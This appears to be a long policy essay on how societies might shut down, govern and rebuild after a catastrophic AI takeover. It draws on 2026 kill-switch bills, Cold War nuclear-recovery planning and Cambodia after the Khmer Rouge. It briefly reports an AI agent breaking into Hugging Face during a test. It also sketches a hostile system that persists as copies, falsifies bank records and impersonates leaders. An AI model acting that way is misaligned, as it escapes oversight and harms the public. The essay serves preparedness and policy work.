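The gap is at least as serious for recovery as for the shutdown. Suppose one country has searched its networks thoroughly and its neighbour has not. Reconnecting may undo the first country's work, but staying apart would deprive both of trade they badly need. Somebody would have to decide when a country was safe to reconnect, and the others would have to trust the decision. A powerful state could abuse that role by declaring its rivals unsafe for years.

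National preparations do not fill this gap. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI. The paper finds that the safety policies under which frontier AI developers test models for dangerous abilities before release fit closely with the early, pre-disaster phases of China's emergency planning. Even two countries with excellent plans would still need to agree on when to reconnect.

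### Who may order a shutdown, and who may end it

Several American bills of 2026 would settle who can stop an AI system, but none had become law by late November. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence.

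Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and one that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

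The bill would not have covered the incident that gave it much of its publicity. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. The agent used an unreleased model. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. This is a serious omission because a takeover could easily begin inside a developer's own test.

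Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would leave the shutdown switch with the companies. On 16 September he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul worried such an open-ended duty might cover search engines and the software doctors use to check prescriptions. Paul offered a committee to study the question, but Kennedy rejected the offer as a further delay. A House bill of the same name followed on 24 September.

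Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in mandatory kill switches in both parties, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while different parties control the White House and Congress. According to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026), Donald Trump said before the vote that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. In Britain, according to the Mondaq article, a member of Parliament has proposed letting the government shut down an AI system, or the data centre running it, when it has probably been compromised and threatens lives or critical infrastructure.

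A critic of the American proposal for a shutdown switch, quoted in Computer Weekly, points out that stopping a rogue agent does not undo what it has already done inside other people's networks. American orders also cannot reach copies that run abroad. A false alarm could shut down something critical, and thieves and forgers would target the switch. The first point matters most for recovery, because work on the damaged networks only begins when the agent stops.

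Whoever can shut the system down will probably also have a large say in when to turn it back on. Under Kennedy's bill that would be the developer, whose negligence might have caused the disaster and whose income depends on an early restart. A government has different temptations, particularly if the emergency has given it powers it wants to keep.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes limits on the emergency powers of American state governors. Legislators wrote many state emergency laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but the laws let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property after any "man-made" disaster, which could include one caused by AI. Cato wants states to set the rules for AI before an emergency, noting that several states restricted their governors' powers only after the COVID-19 pandemic had shown how broad those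 powers were. Pennsylvania's voters, for example, capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

Cato's first proposal is an objective trigger. A governor could not act on public alarm or a company's internal warning alone, and might need findings from a technical body independent of the company involved. Giella's report describes a run of outages in November 2026 that hit email, air travel and banking, while public concern about AI grew. The Trump administration insisted that the incidents were not linked, but a governor with a loosely worded statute could have declared an AI emergency anyway. Cato maintains that its rules would not stop a governor from acting in the first hours of a real crisis. That is true only if the technical body can reach a finding within hours, possibly without working networks.

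The second proposal would have a declaration lapse unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period, such as 14 days. After a Class 2 shutdown, legislators might have no fuel, no flights and no way of hearing about a session. If the declaration lapsed because nobody could reach the capitol, officials would have to break the law or stop distributing food. Cold War governments addressed a similar problem with bunkers and lines of succession. States could also allow a much smaller quorum to renew a declaration for a week at a time.

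Third, Cato would require a new vote and new evidence each time the powers are renewed, and would rule out the most sweeping powers, such as commandeering property, in AI incidents. That exclusion seems wrong for a catastrophe on the scale considered here, when a city might need diesel from a private depot to run its water pumps. A law could permit the seizure of listed goods, with compensation and a record of who took what.

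The demand for new evidence conflicts with Gruetzemacher's approach. He would keep measures against a hostile system in force until somebody verifies that it is gone, while Cato would end emergency powers unless somebody shows that they are still necessary. An official who wanted to stay in power would prefer Gruetzemacher's rule, because nobody can prove that no copy of a system remains.

Disconnecting a network does not require anyone to rule without a legislature, so survivors could use different rules for ending the shutdown and ending emergency rule. An ordinary law, subject to court review, could keep the network disconnected until engineers were satisfied that it was safe to reconnect. The governor's power to suspend statutes or confine people to their districts would expire on a fixed date, even if the network was still disconnected.

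Axios reported in October 2026 that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately planning for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of the story, includes OpenAI's reply that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. However, Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes an executive at the security firm Expel who calls a warning about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet "far-fetched".

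According to Axios, the companies expect a public revolt, and their planning consists mainly of educating members of Congress to influence the laws that follow. Legislators would need the companies' technical knowledge, since few others would understand the system that had failed. But the companies might be liable for the damage, and they would want permission to restart their systems. If Congress waits until after the failure to write its rules, it will be taking advice from these companies during the outage.

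## Plans for recovering from nuclear war, 1950s to 1980s

The first systematic research on how a whole country might recover from catastrophe came out of preparations for nuclear war. RAND, then a young organisation working mainly for the US Air Force, did much of this research. Its economists estimated what Americans would have left after an attack and how quickly they could make more. Meanwhile, officials in Washington and London, often working in secret, prepared governments to take charge of the survivors.

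### Would the survivors envy the dead?

Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at RAND, disputed the common belief that a thermonuclear war would end civilisation. In *How Many Can Be Saved*, Kahn (1959) called such a war a "limited catastrophe", though in some ways an unprecedented one. Its severity would depend heavily on what a country had done beforehand. He thought that for the next ten or fifteen years, a feasible mix of military and civil defence could come close to preserving a reasonable semblance of prewar American society.

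Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) has a chapter titled "Will the Survivors Envy the Dead?" Kahn thought most would not. He expected far more suffering than before the war, including genetic damage from radiation, but thought that most survivors and their descendants could still live normal and happy lives. He also argued that some nuclear wars would be worse than others. In one table, he paired two million American deaths with an economic recovery time of one year, and 160 million deaths with a century.

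His answer depends mainly on health and material conditions. People who survived an AI takeover might be healthy and well supplied but still live under a ruler they could not remove, so the answer for them would also depend on how they were governed.

Kahn's confidence about the economy drew on an estimate by his RAND colleague Paul Clark, which Hill (1987) describes in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, a review for the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Clark assumed that 1,500 megatons of bombs completely destroyed the 50 largest metropolitan areas, which held a third of the population and more than half of manufacturing. He estimated that output a year later would be 56% of its level before the attack, or about as much per person as Americans had produced in 1929 or 1940.

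In Clark's model, output over the following decade depended on a political choice. If survivors kept investment constant and used new equipment to make consumer goods, output after ten years would reach 89% of its old level. If they held consumption flat for the first five years and put the difference into new equipment, it would reach 128%. Somebody would have had to persuade or force a bereaved population to accept five years of flat consumption, but the model did not include a government.

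### The race between stocks and production

In *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, Sidney Winter (1963), another RAND economist, studied how surviving resources would limit production, but did not try to predict what would happen. By his definition, which Hill quotes, an economy is viable if, without outside help, it can keep workers and their families fit and willing to work, meet fixed claims such as defence and care for disabled people, and replace equipment as it wears out.

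Winter's simplest model finds the amount of equipment at which production just covers these needs:

$$L f(K/L) = cL + dK + R$$

Here $L$ is the number of surviving workers and $K$ is the stock of equipment and buildings. The function $f$ gives output per worker, which rises with equipment per worker, but by less and less as equipment is added. On the other side, $c$ is what each worker's household needs to live, $d$ is the share of equipment that wears out, and $R$ is the fixed claims. An economy with more than the required equipment can grow, and one with exactly that amount stagnates. One with less can recover only if it has stored food and rebuilds enough before the food runs out. Winter called this a race between rebuilding and the depletion of stocks.

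As a simplified example, suppose a country has ten months of food in store and produces none on the day after the attack. Production then rises steadily and meets everyone's needs after $T$ months. On average, it covers half of what people eat during that period, so the other half, $T/2$ months of food, must come from the stores. Ten months of food is therefore enough only if full production returns within 20 months.

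If food production recovers fully in 16 months, people use eight of their ten months of stored food. If recovery takes 25 months, they need twelve and a half months of stored food, and they run out a little before the end of month 14, when farms and mills are producing only 55% of what people need. The slower country fails even though its production has risen every month and would have been sufficient eleven months later.

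Rationing could save the slower country. On four-fifths rations, people would use only eight months' worth of ordinary supplies from the stores before production caught up. But Winter's definition requires workers to eat enough to keep working, and hungry workers would rebuild more slowly. In this example, four-fifths rations would still succeed as long as hunger did not lengthen rebuilding from 25 months to more than about 31.

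In 1979 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment used the same idea of a race in *The Effects of Nuclear War*. If stocks ran out first, consumption would fall to the level of new production, which would probably reduce production further. The office thought this spiral would stop at some point, but perhaps not before the United States had returned to the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages. It warned that losing the race could kill as many people in the Soviet Union as the attack itself.

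Winter knew that his model was too optimistic because it treated all equipment as interchangeable. A country may have plenty of machinery but no oil refineries. A 1965 calculation by Wright and Smith, also in Hill's review, shows how much this assumption matters. They simulated an attack that left 82% of American industrial capacity standing. Output fell to zero when they assumed that every industry needed all its usual inputs in the usual proportions, but 78% of the surviving capacity was usable when they assumed that industries could manage without some inputs.

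Real managers would fall between these extremes, since a bakery can do without printed wrappers but not without yeast. The gap between the two results is so wide that an estimate of surviving factories is a poor guide to recovery by itself. Governments can also prepare cheaply by finding out in advance what each essential industry could manage without.

### How fast societies had recovered before

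The US Air Force wanted to know what might follow a nuclear war, so the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied past disasters. His survey for RAND, published in April 1963, covered wartime bombing, revolution and famine. He found no historical evidence that people turn to savagery after a disaster, though he accepted that nobody could prove it would never happen. *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?* (Fraser Institute, 2023) summarises the survey's main cases.

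Hamburg recovered quickly from the firebombing of July and August 1943, which destroyed about half of the city's buildings and killed 40,000 people, less than 3% of those at risk. Electricity, gas and telegraph services were adequate within days, and the central bank reopened on the seventh day. Within a few months, the city had regained 80% of its former productivity. The authorities had sealed off the worst-hit area to concentrate repairs elsewhere.

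Hamburg could rely on the rest of Germany, where about 500,000 of its people moved permanently. In a later article for Econlib, Hirshleifer wrote that a single community struck by disaster usually recovers quickly, with the surrounding society as a safety net. He considered recovery much less certain when a disaster threatens the society itself, and cited the Mayan civilisation and the centuries after the fall of Rome as failures.

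Russia after 1917 is an example of economic collapse across a whole society. The Bolsheviks took over industry, requisitioned grain, conscripted labour and tried to do away with trade and money. By 1920 industrial output was about 20% of its 1913 level and crop yields were 54% of their prewar average. Townspeople got more than half their food through illegal channels. The populations of Moscow and Petrograd fell by more than half. The economy got worse after the Bolsheviks won the civil war, because they were then free to suppress the private trade that had kept it going.

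In March 1921 the government replaced requisitioning with a proportional tax and made private trade legal again. By 1923 industrial output had risen by 75%, but it was still only about 36% of its prewar level.

Trade between town and country also broke down in Germany after 1945, but for a different reason. Hirshleifer blames the Russian breakdown on an ideological attempt to destroy the private incentives that had fed the cities. In Germany and Japan he finds "repressed inflation", which begins when food is short and the government caps its price. Farmers then deliver less to the towns, because the money they get buys little. Townspeople turn to barter and black markets, or leave, and industry loses its workers. If the government responds by seizing crops, farmers may stop growing a surplus. *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2021) quotes a passage of the survey that describes such causes of collapse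 as "more subtle", because there may be no visible destruction.

The occupying powers in Germany kept a price freeze that dated from 1936, although the money in circulation had grown more than tenfold. In April 1947 the official ration was 1,040 calories a day. The western authorities replaced the currency in June 1948, cutting the money supply by 93%, and the economist Ludwig Erhard ended most price controls. Goods reappeared in the shops at once. Short train journeys fell by more than 60% because people no longer had to travel to farms to barter for potatoes.

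The Fraser Institute, which favours free markets, puts most of the blame on price controls. West Germany also had foreign aid and armies that kept order, neither of which would be available after a global catastrophe. In a free market, people without money can also starve while there is still food left. Survivors could ration stored food and still pay farmers enough to make the next crop worth planting.

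West Germany's 1948 currency reform may be more relevant to an AI catastrophe than the bombing of Hamburg is. Most money today exists as entries in bank databases, which a controlling system could falsify or erase without damaging any buildings. In the German reform, each person could at first exchange 40 old marks for 40 new ones. Survivors could similarly give everyone an equal sum in new notes, which would let trade restart before anyone had settled what the old accounts contained.

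### Governments prepared in advance

Hirshleifer (1955) had already argued in *Some Thoughts on the Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster* that politics might matter more than factories. He warned that survivors might leave useful resources idle or put them to antisocial uses, and he wanted the legitimate authorities to prevail over leaders who emerged from the disaster. He later found that emergent leaders in disasters often had specialised knowledge or were less emotionally affected than the officials they replaced, which complicates his earlier preference.

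The American plan for continuity of government was meant to ensure that a lawful president survived. Under the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, the Speaker of the House is next in line after the vice-president, followed by the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet. Officials would have moved to protected sites outside Washington, such as Mount Weather in Virginia, and Congress to a bunker under the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia. President Eisenhower also chose people in advance, including the president of the broadcaster CBS, to run emergency agencies for food, housing and other needs.

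The new president would in principle have answered to Congress and the courts, but there might have been no working Congress. State governors can usually fill vacant Senate seats at once, but House seats need elections, which a ruined state would struggle to hold. The journalist James Mann reports in *The Armageddon Plan* (2004) that planners under Ronald Reagan secretly decided it would be easier to govern without reconvening Congress. This would have kept a president in office but removed the main body that could restrain the president.

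Britain expected to lose its central government, at least for a time. Its plan divided the country into about a dozen regions, each under a commissioner who would probably have been a minister. The commissioner would have directed civil servants, police and troops from a protected headquarters, with full powers of government over the region. Parliament was to pass the necessary emergency law as war approached. Britain had appointed regional commissioners in 1939 too, but central government survived that war and they never had to take full power.

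| | American system | British system |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to authority | The Constitution and a published line of succession | Appointment by the central government, under an emergency law |
| Answerable to | Congress and the courts, if enough members and judges could meet | The central government, if it survived and could make contact |
| End of powers | A fixed date for the presidential term; for civil-defence powers, a proclamation or a vote of Congress | The return of central government, with no fixed date |

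The American arrangement provided better for ending emergency rule. A presidential term ends on 20 January even if the emergency continues, and a cabinet member acting as president would have had to make way for a newly elected Speaker. A 1950 statute let either the president or Congress end a civil-defence emergency, although its emergency powers lapsed in 1974. A British commissioner would have governed until somebody with more authority arrived, and might not have looked hard for that person if he wanted to stay in power.

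Secrecy weakened both systems. In 1963 British activists calling themselves Spies for Peace revealed a headquarters near Reading from which officials were meant to govern the region. The people who lived there had not known about the plan. Survivors are more likely to accept an unfamiliar official if they already know the rules for appointing one. Governments could have published those rules, including when the official's powers would end, while keeping the locations of the bunkers secret.

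American planning also had a gap between central planners and the people who would do the work. In *Vulnerabilities of Social Structure* (1966), Vestermark, Heer and colleagues described the Office of Emergency Planning as a head without a body and the Office of Civil Defense as a body without a head. They thought panic unlikely, except in conditions that planners could deal with in advance, and were more concerned about how institutions would function.

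The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a postwar American government would be strong enough to pay people in ration cards. Owners would hide their stocks if they feared confiscation, so officials might not learn what had survived. The country might break into regions, or come under martial law that was "controlled in theory but decentralized in practice". The Office thought the Soviet government was more likely to stay in control, through food rationing, internal passports and command of transport. The same tools would help a new dictatorship, and they would be ready for use if an AI system had run the country's rationing and identity checks.

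### What the planners left out

The physicist Arthur Katz made the fullest case against the optimists in *Life After Nuclear War* (1982). He argued that a modern country is so interdependent that it might not recover even if enough workers and machines survived. Even an attack much smaller than an all-out exchange could overwhelm hospitals, banks and insurers, and leave nobody sure who owned what. Millions of evacuees would compete for food and housing with the towns that took them in. People would also judge the government for failing to protect them, just when it needed their obedience.

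A Cato Institute paper published the same year, on the social and economic effects of nuclear war, also criticized strategists for not adequately evaluating what a war would do to a complex industrial society. The strategists compared warheads and megatons, and gave less thought to whether the consequences would be acceptable to the nation.

Kahn's defenders could reply that Hirshleifer's cases show people improvising when institutions fail, and that a complicated society has more substitutes to choose from. In *Economic Recovery*, Hirshleifer (1965) expected privation at first but saw no historical reason for pessimism about eventual recovery. The disagreement is partly about scale, because improvisation needs spare capacity nearby, and Katz was describing a country in which every region faced too many demands at once.

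Later models came somewhat closer to Katz's view. A 1979 simulation of the first 24 months after an attack found that even if enough industry survived, recovery was not guaranteed without preparation and active management. Another, from 1980, found that beyond a certain level of damage, people's psychological response held the economy back. Hill noted in 1987 that researchers had done very little analytical work on institutions compared with factories and fuel. His own 300-page survey of recovery excluded continuity of government, so it did not address who would govern.

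Hill also left out the weather, and the Office of Technology Assessment assumed no significant ecological damage in its account of American recovery. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a study in *Science* that made both choices hard to justify. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to bring freezing temperatures to the interiors of continents, even in summer. This effect, called *nuclear winter*, would also threaten countries that no bomb had hit.

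Climate modellers soon argued that the oceans would moderate the cooling, and some preferred the term "nuclear autumn". Simulations since 2007 have found somewhat smaller temperature drops than the first study did, but effects that last for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia. The physics of how smoke cools the Earth is well established, but researchers still dispute how much smoke would form and how much would rise high enough not to be washed out by rain. A 2018 Los Alamos study of a regional war found much less soot reaching that height than earlier studies had.

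A lost harvest changes Winter's race completely. If food production cannot begin for $w$ months and then takes $T$ months to recover fully, a country with $S$ months of food survives only if

$$w + T/2 \leq S$$

Survivors with ten months of food could not get through a year without a harvest on their own, however quickly they might have recovered afterwards. Most would depend on food from outside, perhaps from islands where crops still grew. An AI catastrophe would cause this kind of cooling only if it included large fires or a nuclear war, but people can also lose months of production because they are afraid to switch the power back on.

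### When the attacker may still be running

Most of the Cold War models assumed that the attack would end. Hill noticed this problem and recommended research on how an economy would break up gradually during a prolonged nuclear conflict. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that if more missiles might come, the Soviet government would have to choose between producing as much as possible, which would leave workers and factories exposed, and protecting them, which would reduce production.

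Survivors of a catastrophe caused by an AI system would face a similar choice about electricity and networks. In the faster of the two recoveries above, the country had two months of food to spare. If officials kept the power off for three months while they searched for copies of the system, and food production could not restart without power, the search would cause a collapse, because stores would run out in month 14 with production still about a third below what the country needed.

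This strengthens the case for restoring power before the search is complete, and for keeping machinery that can run without a network. Hill describes a 1975 study in which Van Horn and Crain worried about electronic controls replacing pneumatic ones, which work by air pressure. They were thinking of bomb damage to the controls and to the factories that made them. A pneumatic valve is even more useful after an AI attack, because it has no software that the system could have altered.

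The losses from a catastrophe caused by a controlling system could be very different from those of a nuclear war. If the system killed people with a disease, survivors would have more machinery and stored food per head than before, which would make Winter's equation easier to satisfy, but they would still need people who knew how to use the machinery. If the system attacked only software, nearly everyone would survive the first day with nearly all their equipment, but they would have to feed a full population from shops that could no longer order supplies.

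The plans for government apply less well to an AI attack. After a nuclear attack, officials might not know whether the president was alive, but after an AI attack they might hear the president's voice giving orders and be unable to tell whether the system had produced it. A line of succession sets out who should be in charge, but it does not help people recognise that person over a radio. Local officials would have an advantage because people can meet them face to face. Governments could give these officials printed instructions and codes in sealed envelopes, as militaries have long done for nuclear orders.

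Regional government would help here too, because a system that deceived or captured one commissioner would not control the others. But neighbouring regions would need a way to find out if this happened. Outsiders could hardly have told whether a commissioner with no fixed term, no assembly and no contact with London was serving his region, himself or the attacker.

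## Cambodia after the Khmer Rouge, 1979 to 1993

Cambodians had no plan for recovering from the Khmer Rouge, whereas the governments that planned for recovery from a nuclear war never had to use their plans. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement under Pol Pot, took power in April 1975. They emptied the cities, abolished money and markets, and put most of the population to work in labour camps, largely to grow rice. They ran every part of people's lives and killed about a fifth of the population. In January 1979 a Vietnamese invasion drove the Khmer Rouge out of the capital, Phnom Penh.

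The Khmer Rouge state resembles a hostile AI system more closely than a bomb does, because it governed the people it killed and parts of it survived its defeat. *Cambodia After the Khmer Rouge* (Gottesman 2004), the main history of the twelve years after that defeat, describes a country with no government, no functioning economy and hardly any educated people. Cambodians had to rebuild it during a foreign occupation, a Western embargo and a civil war.

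### How many died, and who was left

Cambodia held a census in 1962 and no other until 1998, so nobody has an exact count of the dead. Demographers instead work out how many people are missing:

$$D_{\text{excess}} = N_{1975} - N_{1979} + B - D_{\text{normal}} + I - O$$

The two $N$ terms are the populations when the regime took power and when it fell. $B$ is the number of births in between, $D_{\text{normal}}$ the deaths that would have happened anyway, and $I$ and $O$ the people who moved in and out. In an example with invented round numbers, the population fell from 8 million to 6.4 million despite 900,000 births, with 500,000 normal deaths and 200,000 people fleeing abroad. That leaves 1.8 million excess deaths. If the population in 1979 was really 6.1 million, the toll rises to 2.1 million, so an error of less than 5% in one headcount changes the death toll by about 17%.

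Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, ran a more detailed version of this calculation, by age and sex, with a range of plausible inputs. His median estimate is 1.9 million excess deaths, or 21% of the population at risk, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 2.8 million. Demographers working for the tribunal that later tried Khmer Rouge leaders estimated 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths, including 800,000 to 1.3 million by violence (*KRT Releases Demographic Survey Results*, 2010). The rest died of hunger, overwork and other causes.

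The politicians' figures are further apart. Pol Pot admitted to 800,000 deaths, according to Country Studies' *Revolutionary Terror*. The government that replaced him claimed 3.3 million, after collecting testimony across the country. Heuveline notes that its officials did not try to remove duplicates, so a death reported by three relatives could be counted three times. The new government also had a motive to accept a high number, since its main claim to rule was that it had ended the killing.

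The same caution applies to figures for skilled survivors. Cultural Survival reports that 45 doctors, 26 pharmacists, 28 dentists and 728 medical students survived, and that 20 of the doctors then left the country. These numbers probably come from the new government, the only body able to count. The government also claimed that about three-quarters of the teachers had died or fled. Fewer than a dozen trained lawyers and judges were still in the country, according to a commonly repeated estimate. Early counts may be too low, because educated people had stayed alive by pretending to be peasants or taxi drivers, and some would have been slow to reveal their education to a new communist government.

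Twenty-five doctors for more than six million people is about one for every quarter of a million. Even if the true number of doctors was double, the shortage was extreme. Almost half of the doctors who had survived the regime emigrated, so having intact countries nearby harmed Cambodia as well as helping it. The medical students were a larger asset than the doctors, and the medical faculty reopened within about a year to finish training them.

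### A government of defectors

Vietnam chose Cambodia's next government before invading. In early December 1978, about seventy exiles and defectors founded a "front for national salvation" near the border. On 25 December, some 150,000 Vietnamese troops crossed into Cambodia (Deth, 2009, *The People's Republic of Kampuchea 1979*). Phnom Penh fell on 7 January 1979, and the next day the front set up a ruling council under Heng Samrin (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1979). Many survivors probably did not yet know that the old government had fallen.

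Heng Samrin and Hun Sen had both been Khmer Rouge officers. Hun Sen fled to Vietnam in 1977, became foreign minister at 26 and was prime minister by 1985. *Cambodia After the Khmer Rouge* describes an upper rank made up of former Khmer Rouge cadres who had defected because they feared for their lives during the purges. Cambodians who had spent the Pol Pot years in Vietnam filled other posts.

Defectors were useful for practical reasons. They knew the country and the enemy, they could give orders, and their presence made it harder to describe the new government as purely Vietnamese. They also showed Khmer Rouge soldiers that it was possible to change sides and survive. The objection is that someone who left the regime when it began murdering people like him may not have disapproved of it before. Such people may also keep the habits of secrecy and command they learned there, and they have little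 reason to want a thorough investigation.

The new state tried to limit guilt to a few leaders. Official speeches blamed the "Pol Pot–Ieng Sary clique", and in August 1979 a court in Phnom Penh sentenced both men to death in their absence. Their American defence lawyer denounced them. The trial had little value as an inquiry into the facts, but it showed thousands of minor officials that they could safely work for the new state, which badly needed people who could run a district.

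Survivors of an AI catastrophe would face the same choice about engineers and officials who had worked for the system. They could exclude these people, as the Allies at first tried to do with Nazi officials in Germany, or employ them and risk creating a new ruling class with something to hide. Cambodia employed Khmer Rouge defectors without limiting how long they could stay in charge. Frolov's *The Making of the Cambodian People's Party* traces how a fragmented resistance to Pol Pot became the party that has dominated the country ever since. Hun Sen remained prime minister until 2023, when his son took over.

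The Cambodian People's Party still bases part of its claim to govern on the rescue of 1979. Deth reports that after the party won the 2008 election, one of its lawmakers said voters had shown gratitude to the party that liberated them from the Khmer Rouge. Many of those voters had not been born in 1979. A group that defeats a controlling system earns a claim to govern in the first months, when somebody has to, but survivors would be wise to write down the date on which that claim ends.

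### Going home, planting and teaching

The camps emptied at once. People set off on foot to find relatives and their old villages, and the new authorities mostly let them go, though they kept Phnom Penh closed to returning residents for months. These departures reduced the food supply. Part of the ripe rice crop went unharvested, hungry families ate seed and slaughtered draft animals, and farmers planted far less than usual in 1979. Cambodians began Winter's race between stocks and production with hardly any stocks.

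To restart farming, the government organised villagers into *krom samaki*, or solidarity groups, usually of ten to fifteen families. Each group shared its land, tools and surviving oxen and divided the crop, with some provision for widows and people who could not work. Pooling made sense when one family had an ox, another a plough, and a third had lost every adult man. But people who had just escaped forced collective labour did not want more of it, and families increasingly farmed their own plots, though the groups still existed officially. Deth quotes the historian David Chandler's verdict that collectivism was dead by 1989, when new laws let farmers pass land to their children.

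Trade also resumed before the government had a policy for it. The Khmer Rouge had abolished Cambodia's currency, so markets ran on rice, gold and foreign banknotes, and the state paid its employees in rice. In March 1980 the government issued a new riel. There were no old notes to exchange, so it put the riel into circulation through wages and other spending. The new currency worked partly because people could still use rice and gold when they did not trust the notes.

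Schools officially reopened in September 1979. Nearly a million primary pupils enrolled in the first year, with about 20,000 teachers, most of whom had little or no training. The guiding slogan was that those who knew a lot would teach those who knew a little, and those who knew a little would teach those who knew nothing. New teachers took courses of weeks or a few months, and some classes met under trees, where pupils wrote on the ground.

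The slogan is a sound rule for any collapse that leaves few experts, as long as the subject tolerates mistakes. A teacher with little training can still get a child to read, but a poorly trained surgeon or grid engineer can kill people. Survivors would need to keep their few experts for fields like these and for training successors.

### Food for survivors and for the Khmer Rouge

Western newspapers warned in the autumn of 1979 that two million Cambodians might die by Christmas. Many people starved, but a famine on that scale did not happen. In the first year, before foreign food arrived in quantity, people survived largely by foraging, fishing, trading and planting what they could. The 1980 rice harvest, helped by foreign seed, was more than double that of 1979, though still less than half the prewar peak.

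Vietnam, itself poor, sent rice, medical teams and advisers, and paired its provinces with Cambodian ones to share the work. The Soviet Union and its allies supplied food, fuel, lorries and technicians, and took in Cambodian students. Soviet dockers helped run the main seaport. The large Western relief operation began in October 1979 under UNICEF and the International Committee of the Red Cross, and donors had spent more than $600 million by the end of 1981.

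Whoever handled relief gained power. The government in Phnom Penh wanted aid agencies to stop feeding people along the Thai border, where the Khmer Rouge had retreated. UNICEF and the Red Cross refused because hundreds of thousands of hungry civilians were there as well. Oxfam accepted the condition and worked inside the country. One of the relief effort's clear successes was at the border, where farmers from the interior came on foot or by oxcart and carried home tens of thousands of tonnes of rice and seed.

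The same border operation also fed the Khmer Rouge. In 1979 their fighters came out of the forest starving and sick. With relief food, Thai shelter and Chinese weapons, they recovered and fought on for almost two decades. Neither agency policy was obviously wrong. Supplying the border helped restore the organisation that had caused the disaster, but cutting it off would have starved civilians whom the Khmer Rouge held.

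Outside powers gave the Khmer Rouge political help too. In September 1979 the UN General Assembly voted 71 to 35 to let the ousted regime keep Cambodia's seat. China, the United States and the non-communist states of Southeast Asia regarded the new government as a Vietnamese puppet, and India was the only non-communist country to recognise it. In 1982 the Khmer Rouge formed a coalition in exile with royalist and republican groups. The coalition's president was Prince Sihanouk, whom the Khmer Rouge had held prisoner in his palace. The government that ran most of Cambodia had no UN seat throughout the 1980s.

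The seat affected what aid Cambodia could receive. When the emergency programme ended in 1982, Western governments refused to give *development aid*, meaning help to rebuild rather than just keep people alive. UN agencies also withheld it because their members did not recognise the government. A donor could give a clinic medicine but not help the ministry train doctors, or send food but not repair the irrigation system that would have made the food aid unnecessary. These limits were especially damaging because the country had so few experts. Western governments wanted to make the occupation expensive for Vietnam, but much of the harm fell on ordinary Cambodians.

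### What aid cost in independence

Eastern aid came with supervision. A review of *Cambodia After the Khmer Rouge* says that Vietnamese advisers picked the core group of Cambodian communists who built the state and guided its early policies. The first prime minister, Pen Sovan, lost his post after a few months in 1981 and spent about ten years in Vietnamese custody. According to Deth, Pen Sovan later claimed that the senior Vietnamese adviser Le Duc Tho had reminded him of the 150,000 Vietnamese troops in Cambodia and told him there was nothing he could do about it.

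According to *Lessons of Cambodia*, Vietnam also announced that Cambodia's natural resources would help pay for rebuilding. Many Cambodians who were overjoyed to be free of Pol Pot suspected that the Vietnamese had come for those resources. In the mid-1980s, under a programme called K5, the government conscripted huge numbers of civilians to clear forest and build defences along the Thai border to contain the Khmer Rouge. The conscripts included people who had survived forced labour under the Khmer Rouge. Many conscripts caught malaria or stepped on mines.

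Even so, the same review of Gottesman's book finds that the leaders, who at first depended heavily on the Vietnamese, became more assertive as they gained experience and built their own followings. By 1989, when the Vietnamese army left, the state could survive without it. The occupation had also protected Cambodians from the likely return of the Khmer Rouge. Survivors who accept an army's protection can regain some independence later, provided the protector comes to see more reason to leave than to stay. Vietnam did, largely because its Soviet funding was shrinking.

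Deth interviewed nearly twenty people who had lived through the 1980s and found that many, whatever they thought of the government, remembered a poor but fairly safe and just society. They were comparing it with the Cambodia of 2009, which had far more money and, in their view, far more crime and corruption. The sample is small, and people often remember their youth fondly.

Much of that money arrived after the peace agreement of October 1991. From February 1992 to September 1993 the UN took responsibility for administering Cambodia, the first time it had done so for an independent member state. The mission involved about 22,000 soldiers, police and civilians and cost over $1.5 billion. It brought home more than 350,000 refugees and ran an election in May 1993. About 90% of registered voters took part, even though the Khmer Rouge had refused to disarm and threatened to disrupt the vote.

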